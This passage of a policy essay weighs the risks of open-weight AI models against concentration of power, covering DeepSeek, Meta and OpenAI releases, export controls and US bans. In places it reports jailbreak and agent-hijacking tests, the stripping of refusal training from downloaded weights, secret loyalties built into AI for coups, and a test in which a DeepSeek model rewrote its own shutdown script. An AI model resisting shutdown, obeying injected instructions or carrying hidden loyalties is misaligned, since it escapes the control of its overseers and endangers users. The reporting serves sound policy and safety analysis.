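At first, capability limits would hardly affect a developer such as DeepSeek. The leading companies would reach each limit months earlier, and while they waited for permission to go further, open models would get closer to the best closed ones. That would achieve part of what Liu wants without forcing Anthropic to publish its weights. But if the export controls kept DeepSeek from training a model large enough to reach the limit, the leaders could wait there with little risk that others would catch up.

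Once open-weight developers reached the limit, the same rules would be harder for them to meet than for closed companies. A closed company can satisfy an evaluator by monitoring how customers use its model, blocking dangerous requests and promising to withdraw the model if something goes wrong. An open developer cannot rely on these safeguards after people have downloaded the weights, so it would have to show that its model was safe without them.

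Amodei's earlier ideas had the same effect. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for outside testing of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) explains that governments could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. A government can order a company to close an API, but it can't recall every copy of model weights that people have downloaded, so officials would have good reason to refuse permission for an open release.

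The waiting period before a model can be used to build its successor would also be hard to apply to open models. A closed company can keep a new model from its own researchers for 60 days, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, any laboratory in the world can use them for AI research immediately. To have the same effect on an open model, the rule would have to delay publication, so everyone who relies on open models would have to wait too.

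An American law would not bind DeepSeek in Hangzhou, although it could restrict the American cloud companies that host its models. American open-weight developers would have to obey it, so strict limits that applied only in the United States could leave China with an even larger share of the world's best open models. Global limits would need China's agreement, and Chinese officials would have little reason to accept a rule that stopped their companies from publishing while the chip controls stayed in place.

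A fairer arrangement would give open developers a standard they could meet. For instance, an agency could limit the capability of models with published weights to a fixed distance below the most capable closed model, and raise the limit as safeguards improved. DeepSeek's December risk policy is somewhat similar, since the company examines a model most strictly when it matches the leading closed ones. The agency's limit would guarantee the public a good free model but also keep the companies with closed models ahead.

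## What dangers does open release add, and how do they weigh against concentration?

The main objection to Liu's remedy is that a company can't take a model back once people have downloaded its weights. In 2025 OpenAI found that one open model added little to what attackers could already do, but open models have improved a great deal since. As they near the frontier, they add more danger but also do more to stop a few companies from having the best AI to themselves. The best-known research on how a small group could seize power with AI recommends sharing the strongest models among several independent institutions, which would not require publishing the weights.

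### What a developer gives up

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer loses the control it would have over a closed model and can no longer see how people use it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can release a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes some of the strongest open models and so has little reason to exaggerate the risks.

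Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who hold the weights can undo that training. Only one team needs the skill to do this, because it can share the altered copy with people who couldn't have made it themselves. A business can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when it uses harmless data to adapt the model to its own work. If the developer later finds a serious flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

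Large models are expensive to run, which limits misuse as well as the benefits Liu hopes for. Tse and colleagues therefore think that the largest open models mainly help attackers with money and expertise. This is only partly reassuring, because a criminal gang could easily afford to run V4-Pro. Eight H200 chips are enough, and they rent for $38.40 an hour at Spheron's November price.

Open weights help defenders too. A hospital or power company can run a model on its own machines to look for weaknesses in its software without sending confidential code to a supplier. Whether this makes up for the help to attackers depends largely on which side adapts faster.

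### Marginal risk

Researchers call the danger that a release adds its marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it as the increase in risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not

A model that explains only what any textbook explains has almost no marginal risk, however alarming its answers look.

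An open model behind the frontier can still add danger, because safeguards limit how much help attackers get from better closed models. Suppose the best closed model could carry out a dangerous task in 60 of every 100 attempts, but the company's safeguards stop 95% of such requests. An attacker would succeed 3 times in 100. An open model with its safeguards removed that succeeded in only 20 of 100 attempts would give the attacker almost seven times as many successes.

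Marginal risk therefore depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones and how well companies guard the closed ones. It grows as open models approach the frontier, because fewer other tools can do the same things and defenders have had less time to prepare. The Decoder reports that UK AISI warned about the shorter preparation time when it found that open models' lag in cybersecurity had shrunk.

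The order of releases matters too. Once one company has published a model with a dangerous ability, a second company adds little by publishing another that is equally good. But small increases add up if every developer compares its model only with the last one. Ten releases that each raised the risk by 5% would together raise it by 63%:

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

DeepSeek's December risk policy uses this kind of comparison. If a model is weaker than the strongest open model in a given risk area, DeepSeek can publish it under standard procedures, according to ChinaTechNews. If it matches or beats the strongest open model but trails the leading closed ones, DeepSeek must also analyse how close it comes to the company's red lines, reduce the risks, consider a phased release and get the ethics committee's approval.

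When a competitor publishes a stronger model, a DeepSeek model can drop to the lowest of these tiers and avoid the extra checks, even though its abilities haven't changed. How strictly DeepSeek checks its models therefore depends partly on the least cautious of the leading open developers.

### How well the safeguards work

Early in 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek's R1 with 50 jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards. R1 blocked none of them (Fortune, 2025).

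CAISI published a larger comparison that September. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI also tried to hijack agents by giving them malicious instructions while they worked on a user's task. Agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents based on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

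These results are weaker evidence against openness than they look. A jailbreak needs only prompts, not access to the weights, so both teams mainly measured how well DeepSeek had trained its models to refuse. A closed model with equally poor training would also have complied with the prompts, although its owner could have quickly added a filter.

According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, so it did not test the filters on DeepSeek's servers. That is a fair test of the downloadable models, but it may understate the safety of DeepSeek's app. The tested models also date from 2025, and V4 may behave differently. Kimi K3, which is not a DeepSeek model, has weak safeguards too. In 2026 the British and American institutes found that it helped with offensive hacking without refusing, according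 to The Decoder.

Concordia AI came closer to measuring the effect of running a model without its provider's filters, as anyone who downloads it can. In a November 2026 test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them, ChinaTechNews reports. Concordia's framework with Z.ai, published the same month, leaves out loss of control because its authors saw no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The shutdown test provides a little evidence that it does, though editing a script in a test falls far short of escaping human control.

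### Biology, hacking and real attacks

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI made the most direct attempt to measure marginal risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as a well-funded attacker might. They then compared it with closed models and open ones, including DeepSeek's R1-0528.

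The altered model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its high-risk threshold. A model crosses that threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful new help in creating known biological threats. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI chose a demanding test, but it was judging a product it wanted to release.

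On questions about laboratory know-how and troubleshooting, gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and R1-0528 did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The best models came within five points of the estimated score for human experts. R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test on which people averaged 22.6%, according to a Chinese translation on Huxiu of work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. These are written tests, and an attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill.

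The 1.2-point gap means that gpt-oss could do almost nothing in this area that closed models couldn't. But it also means that a copy without safeguards could help with nearly every task that OpenAI's best model at the time could do but would refuse. Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, still consider it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. The 2025 results are also becoming outdated, since newer open models such as Kimi K3 are better at hacking.

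Records of real attacks can't settle the matter because misuse of closed models is much easier to detect. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. Anthropic could detect this because the attackers had to use its service, whereas an open model's developer would not have seen them running the model on their own machines.

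One well-documented harm comes from open models that generate images rather than text. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that offenders were using them to make child sexual abuse images. Offenders could run these models on their own computers, where no company could see what they made.

Even legitimate use is hard to track. In a joint report, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use was difficult to trace. It concluded that the risks were growing as the models became more capable. Even so, its first group of recommendations was about building an American alternative.

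### What DeepSeek discloses

In September 2025 DeepSeek became the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its models, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025). The research covered R1 and V3 and found open models particularly vulnerable to attack. In its *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and considerably higher with the company's filters. This is milder than CAISI's verdict, but DeepSeek too found that much of the protection came from filters that don't come with the weights.

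The December policy requires DeepSeek to test every model it may publish without those filters, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports. The company will examine what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well the safeguards work. 刘晓洁 explains that the first two differ because a model may be able to deceive people without tending to do so.

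If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can postpone the release, publish a different version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技. The staff who test a model must be independent of those who manage its release. Each future model card, the document that accompanies a release, must name the risks DeepSeek assessed and explain why it decided to publish the model.

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and it has not promised to publish its full analysis of how far its most capable models are from a red line. Outsiders can repeat many of the tests on the published weights, but too late to affect the decision to release them.

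### Power in a few hands

Studies of misuse mostly cover what criminals, terrorists or foreign spies might do with a model. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, examines what the model's owners or a government might do with it. People who want to seize power today need soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and can be stopped if enough of them refuse. Advanced AI could remove the need for that cooperation.

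The report describes three ways this might happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to one person. The leaders of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into its systems, so that military robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Or a few executives or officials could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design.

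Exclusive access is an extreme version of Liu's *2077* future, and open models would reduce the danger if they were nearly as good as the secret one. They would do little to stop a leader from replacing soldiers with obedient machines. They might even help the leader, because a company can refuse to supply a closed model for that purpose but can't stop a government from using an open one it has already downloaded. Outsiders could search published weights for a secret loyalty, but if they missed it, every copy of the model would contain it.

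Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to set and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and give several stakeholders access to their best systems. They want governments to supervise the companies more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. None of this requires a company to publish its weights. If a parliament, the courts and rival companies all had access to the best model, a small group would find it harder to overpower them. Ordinary people could still be left with weaker AI, so these measures wouldn't resolve Liu's complaint about social mobility.

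*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how citizens could lose power without a coup. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work, that need would shrink, and strikes would no longer hurt employers much. Competition would push even well-meaning companies and states to replace people with AI.

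Open weights would not restore the workers' bargaining power, because their employers could download the same model. Cheap open models might even speed up the change by letting more employers replace staff. Kulveit and colleagues propose monitoring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence through measures such as regulation and taxes, and strengthening democratic institutions. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine take a position closer to Liu's in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They compare future governments to oil-rich states, which don't depend on their citizens for income and so can neglect them. They want AI to spread widely through society, with stronger democratic institutions and technical defences against catastrophe.

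*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recognises both dangers. It says that open models distribute power and warns that some models could concentrate a great deal of power if their developers kept them closed.

Nobody has a common measure for the harm of an attack and the loss of political freedom. When the evidence is this thin, the reversible choice usually makes more sense, which favours keeping a dangerous model closed until people understand it better. But the decision to keep it closed can be reversed only while someone outside the company can still challenge it, and it could become as permanent as publication if a small group used the secret model to take over a state.

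### Between closed and open

A fixed delay would give software companies and governments time to repair weaknesses before attackers had the weights. It would also add to an open developer's existing lag. CAISI put V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier, so publishing it three months later would have put it about eleven months behind. A leading closed company would have to publish its weights fairly quickly to help the public at all. If Anthropic published each model a year after launch, it would usually be weaker than the best open models people already had.

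Staged access gives selected users a model before everyone else. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August because of the model's potential for misuse, as Tse and colleagues describe. Security partners tested it in controlled settings, then more people gained access and Z.ai opened the API. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. The testers could look for problems while Z.ai could still change its plans. Liu would get the open release he wants only if the developer completes the last stage. Until then, the chosen organisations would have better AI than everyone else, which is what he objects to.

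Developers could also release models with all but the most dangerous abilities. The most durable method so far is to remove hazardous material from the data before training, because users can't restore knowledge the model never had. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which filtered models resisted later tampering much better than models with safeguards added after training, and did just as well on unrelated tasks.

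Users could still supply the missing information, for example by connecting the model to a search engine. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because repairing software takes many of the same skills as attacking it. Some researchers have tried to confine dangerous abilities to parts of a model that the developer can leave out of the release, but only at small scale.

For most people, this would be the best compromise. A student, shopkeeper or programmer would lose almost nothing if a model knew little about dangerous viruses, though some medical researchers would need another source for that information. But Casper and colleagues note that private companies have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open models. A company would be paying for research that benefits everyone, so governments may need to fund some of it.

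Publicly owned compute addresses a different part of Liu's problem, a few companies' control of resources. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. OpenAI was using about 320 times as much computing power at the end of 2025, so a machine of this size could not train a competitor to OpenAI's best models. But it could run several hundred copies of V4-Pro for universities, hospitals and small firms that can't afford their own chips. The operator could also watch for misuse, which nobody can do when people run the weights privately. Users would then depend on the state instead of a company, and the state might be able to read what they asked.

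## Can the world rely on companies to keep publishing their best models?

The world probably can't rely on companies to keep publishing their best models. OpenAI and Meta argued for spreading AI widely and later kept their best models closed, though both still publish weaker ones. DeepSeek publishes the models it sells, but nothing obliges it to continue. The Chinese and American governments have also begun to set conditions on open models or their use.

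### OpenAI's change of course

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) presented itself as a non-profit company that could put humanity's interests first because it did not have to earn a return. It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the press release that day, but in this copy the phrase ends "as is possible safely". The founders therefore seem to have made safety a condition from the start, although "safely" is missing from OpenAI's page today.

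The announcement contained no promise to release every model. OpenAI said it would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents. Its backers had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. In 2026 it planned to spend $50 billion on compute in one year, 50 times the original commitment.

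In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI was founded, its cofounder and research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Elon Musk and others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He explained that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that sharing the science was mainly useful for recruitment in the meantime. OpenAI published the email in 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk.

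OpenAI's public wording moved the same way. In 2015 it wrote of distributing AI itself, but on an early mission page, from when it had 60 staff, it promised to distribute the benefits of AGI widely. A closed company can keep the later promise by selling a useful service or sharing its profits. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces the mission through the company's tax filings and shows that in 2018 OpenAI dropped a sentence about openly sharing its plans and capabilities.

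Soon afterwards, in February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It published the full version nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In between, its leaders set up a profit-making company because they expected to need billions of dollars for computing, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

In June 2020 OpenAI launched GPT-3 through an API and did not release the weights. It said that sales would help pay for research, that few others could afford to run such a large model, and that an API would let it cut off people who misused the model. Three months later Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3. In 2023 OpenAI declined to disclose the size of GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

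Safety concerns explain OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 quite well, but not why it kept withholding GPT-3 for years. Other developers soon published much stronger models, so releasing GPT-3 would have added almost no danger. OpenAI's need for income, which grew with every larger model, explains more. OpenAI returned to open weights with gpt-oss in August 2025, but it kept its better models closed.

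### Meta's change of course

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made much the same case two years before Liu. On 23 July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. In an accompanying letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg wrote that open models would give more people access to AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies.

He also had business reasons. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he didn't want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. Meta earned its money from advertising rather than selling access to models, so he thought publishing Llama would not reduce its revenue. He expected Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry from 2025.

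That did not happen. Many developers were disappointed by Llama 4 in April 2025, and Meta held back Behemoth, its largest version. Zuckerberg then spent billions of dollars on a new AI laboratory. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Meta's main releases since the letter show the change:

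| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Published |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Published |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Published |
| 12 October 2026 | Wonder and Wonder Full | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Published |

Meta said the Wonder models could compete at the frontier, according to *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026). Three days later it published Muse Spark Open, which its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called the most capable American open-weight model to date. The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) links the closed models to Zuckerberg's decision to compete more directly with OpenAI and Anthropic. As that competition grows, Meta can rely less on his 2024 argument that giving models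 away costs it nothing.

Competition also brought Meta back to open weights. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that when Meta released Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open-source models so that they could compete better with Chinese ones. Like OpenAI, Meta now gives away good models but keeps better ones to itself. The free models may be enough for someone who needs cheap AI for ordinary work, but Liu wants everyone to have the most advanced AI, which neither company offers.

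### Could DeepSeek go the same way?

DeepSeek has some of the same reasons to close its models that OpenAI had in 2019. It has just taken large sums from outside investors, and it would need far more money to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. Shareholders who buy in after its planned stock market listing may want higher profits. Its December risk policy also lets it withhold a model it considers too dangerous.

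DeepSeek's investors have less influence than Microsoft had, since most have no votes. But Liang's control protects openness only as long as he believes in it. He has already changed his mind about taking outside investment, and if he changed it about publishing too, nobody inside the company could easily overrule him.

DeepSeek has also never had the best model, so nobody knows whether it would publish one that customers would pay very high prices to use. Meta's example suggests that a company may stop publishing its best models even without being far ahead. Meta kept Muse Spark closed after a year in which its open models had fallen behind.

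The best evidence that DeepSeek means to stay open is the software it published in October. Brand and Lambert write that DeepInfer is the system DeepSeek uses to run its own models and is probably far more efficient on them than the existing open tools. Other leading laboratories have similar systems but keep them private. Outside estimates put DeepSeek's gross margin with this software at up to 90%, where:

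gross margin = 1 − cost ÷ price

A margin of 90% means charging ten times the cost of producing the tokens. Liang's rule of six times the equipment cost would give a fairly similar margin of 83%. At a 90% margin, a host that matched DeepSeek's efficiency could halve its price and still take in five times its costs.

When DeepSeek released DeepInfer, it gave away part of the cost advantage that Liang believed made publishing the weights safe for the business. The release is better evidence of commitment than a statement of principle because it may cost the company money. However, DeepSeek may expect to stay ahead of the hosts by improving its private version.

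DeepSeek has also kept the MIT licence while, as Brand and Lambert note, licences elsewhere have become more restrictive. The licence gives people lasting rights to the models DeepSeek has released, but no right to the next one. A large customer could ask for more, for example a contract requiring DeepSeek to hand over the weights of any future model it stopped selling.

### When one developer stops

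If DeepSeek alone stopped publishing, people could turn to Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba or Xiaomi. Suppose each of these five companies had a one-in-three chance of stopping within the next few years. If they decided independently, the chance that all five would stop is tiny:

(1 ÷ 3)⁵ ≈ 0.4%

But all five are Chinese. If there were also a 10% chance that the Chinese government would order them all to stop, the risk of losing all five would be over 10%, and adding more Chinese companies would hardly reduce it. These probabilities are invented, but they show why adding a developer in a second country would reduce the risk more than adding a sixth Chinese one.

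Even if every developer stopped publishing models, people would keep the ones they had downloaded. Those would still be good enough for routine work, but they would become less and less useful against competitors with newer models. If open models were six months behind the best closed ones when releases stopped, they would be 18 months behind a year later.

Outsiders could slow this decline by training the old weights further, as DeepSeek did with V4-Flash, but they would need their own data and methods. They could also connect an old model to a search engine to look up recent facts. Neither would give them the larger models that closed companies could train in the meantime.

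### China's proposed export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, according to the official announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The ministries excluded technology that was already public through open-source release or academic papers. They took comments until 15 November.

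Size can matter for models that are not yet public. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the proposal restricts models with more than 2 trillion parameters. V4-Pro is below that limit, with 1.7 trillion. If V4.1-Pro grows in the same proportion as V4.1-Flash did, it will be above the limit, with about 3 trillion.

Restricted doesn't mean banned. Companies that open-source AI technology would get an automatic licence, and the commerce ministry's spokesperson said this would basically let them export as soon as they had filed the paperwork. The rules treat the main ways of offering a restricted model abroad differently:

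| How people abroad get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Small version on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Other local installation abroad | Export licence |

The proposal favours open release over a private deal to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines. But it would also give the government a procedure that it could later tighten. If officials ended automatic approval, a Chinese company could no longer legally publish a restricted model without their consent. Brand and Lambert thought many people had overreacted to the proposal, but acknowledged the worry that China could later use the framework for stricter regulation.

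The 14 banned technologies are a more immediate problem, because the automatic licences apply only to restricted ones. The banned group includes AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, while AI-assisted searches for software flaws are only restricted. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the ban would also cover core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data. Officials would have to decide whether a general model that can write malicious code falls under the ban. As open models get better at hacking, that decision could determine whether their developers may publish them.

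An interim rule took effect immediately. Until the ministries finish revising the list, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreign owner take control of it. They must name the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value. A developer that releases free weights can't name everyone who might download them, as it could name a customer who signs a contract.

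By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to an account linked to the state broadcaster and cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The rule has not stopped DeepSeek from publishing so far. It released new weights for V4.1-Flash on 17 October, the day after the rule began.

The government may have been more concerned about foreign buyers than about DeepSeek. Brand and Lambert mention the view that it wanted to prevent more deals like Meta's purchase of the Chinese start-up Manus, which Chinese authorities ordered Meta to undo in April. The requirement to register a change of control fits this explanation. But officials have also considered going further. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) carries a Reuters report that in July they discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance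 and Z.ai restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

The ministry's spokesperson promised more help with technology exports among members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an international body that China has promoted. Anyone can now download DeepSeek's weights, whatever their country's relations with China. If access to new models came to depend on membership, it would become a reward for friendly governments.

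### The American order on DeepSeek

The US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they already have. It issued Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01 under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order doesn't apply to their national security systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the order's main terms from the Federal Register of 20 October.

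The Department of Homeland Security's order banning DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies dates from 24 July, almost three months before the department disclosed it. The order cannot have been a response to the October version of V4.1-Flash, which came out a couple of days before the disclosure (Chen, 2026, *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*). The department cited security risks. China's foreign ministry objected that the United States was using national security to politicise technology and trade (The Dispute Index, 2026, *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response*).

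American companies and universities can still download DeepSeek's weights. The order affects organizations outside government mainly because it also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". A software firm that hopes to sell to a federal agency therefore has a reason to avoid DeepSeek, even if it runs the model on American machines and sends no data to China.

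It is unclear how broadly this phrase applies. Brand and Lambert ask whether it covers adapted versions of DeepSeek's models, or models trained on those models' outputs. Nvidia's Nemotron is the obvious case, because DeepSeek's models played a large part in its training. If officials read the phrase broadly, they could bar the government from using an American open model while trying to reduce the government's dependence on Chinese ones.

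### One dependence for another?

Someone who switches from Claude to a downloaded DeepSeek model still depends on DeepSeek for improvements and inherits whatever it trained the current model to say or avoid. But while Anthropic can close an account immediately, DeepSeek can't take back the weights, so users would have time to find another model if it stopped publishing.

Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and not to undermine the state. DeepSeek complied in part by filtering answers in its app, which in early 2025 sometimes deleted an answer while users were reading it. People who run the weights themselves avoid these filters, but some of the censorship is built into the model.

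In January 2025 the testing company Promptfoo asked R1 more than 1,300 questions on subjects such as Taiwan, Tiananmen Square and Xi Jinping, and the model refused about 85% of them. Promptfoo chose topics it expected the Chinese government to censor, so the figure does not describe ordinary use. Promptfoo also found the censorship crude and easy to avoid by rewording a question. In CAISI's 2025 tests, which used downloaded weights, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

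A refusal at least lets users know that something is missing. CrowdStrike, an American security company, found a less visible effect in November 2025 when it asked R1 to write code. The code had serious security flaws in 19% of cases when the request mentioned nothing sensitive. When CrowdStrike added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27%. CrowdStrike had no evidence that DeepSeek intended this, and suggested it might be a side effect of training the model to follow the party's views. A user would be unlikely to notice the difference without running the same test many times.

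### What users can change

People who hold the weights can retrain them. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of R1 without the political censorship. Its experts identified about 300 censored topics, which the company used to assemble about 40,000 prompts in several languages. It then trained the model to give factual answers and reported that this had not weakened the model's mathematics or reasoning. DeepSeek's licence allowed Perplexity to release the altered model publicly, which no customer could do with a closed model.

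Smaller organisations can adapt a model more cheaply through low-rank adaptation. The weights of a model form large grids of numbers called matrices. Instead of changing a whole matrix W, the developer keeps it as it is and trains two much thinner ones, A and B, whose product is added to it:

new W = W + B × A

If W has 7,000 rows and 7,000 columns, it contains 49 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain 224,000 numbers together, less than half a percent as many. The developer has far fewer numbers to train but still needs enough memory to hold the whole model. Several adaptations can share one copy of the original model.

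Retraining doesn't always remove an unwanted behaviour completely. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller version of Perplexity's model in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. It answered freely at full precision, but some of the party-approved answers returned after the researchers compressed its weights to save memory. Many people use compressed models because they can't afford enough chips for the full ones, so they need to test the version they will run.

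Users can also correct only the biases they know about. Perplexity could list censored topics because China's political taboos are well known. Without DeepSeek's training data, nobody has a similar list of the model's less obvious biases, such as the effect on code for Tibet. All these tests predate V4. Closed American models have biases too, but users can't remove them by retraining the weights.

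### Western open models as a second source

American companies became much stronger competitors in open models in October 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged that Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam had in many ways halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Excluding these two models, he counted more than 20 Chinese models better than the best Western one. The French company Mistral had announced a strong model, Mistral Large 4, but had not yet released its weights.

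American open models are still behind Chinese ones. Meta claimed that Muse Spark Open matched and sometimes beat two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but Lambert pointed out that these had come out in August and July. A buyer who wants a Western open model therefore gets one that is further behind the best closed models.

Some of the new models suit people without a data centre better than DeepSeek's do. Muse Spark Open can run on Apple's M5 Ultra chips. The much smaller Muse Glimmer needs only a Mac or a PC with one graphics card, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push* (2026). Users of these models are also less exposed to Chinese export rules and to the American order on DeepSeek.

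Users' rights depend on the licence. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open well above Beam, but Beam has the more permissive licence. A business that wants an American model with the freedom of DeepSeek's MIT licence has to accept a weaker one.

Western companies could also stop publishing, and some might if Chinese companies stopped first. Zuckerberg presents Meta's open models partly as an answer to Chinese competition. If Beijing ended open releases, Meta would lose that reason to give its models away, just when users abroad most needed another source.
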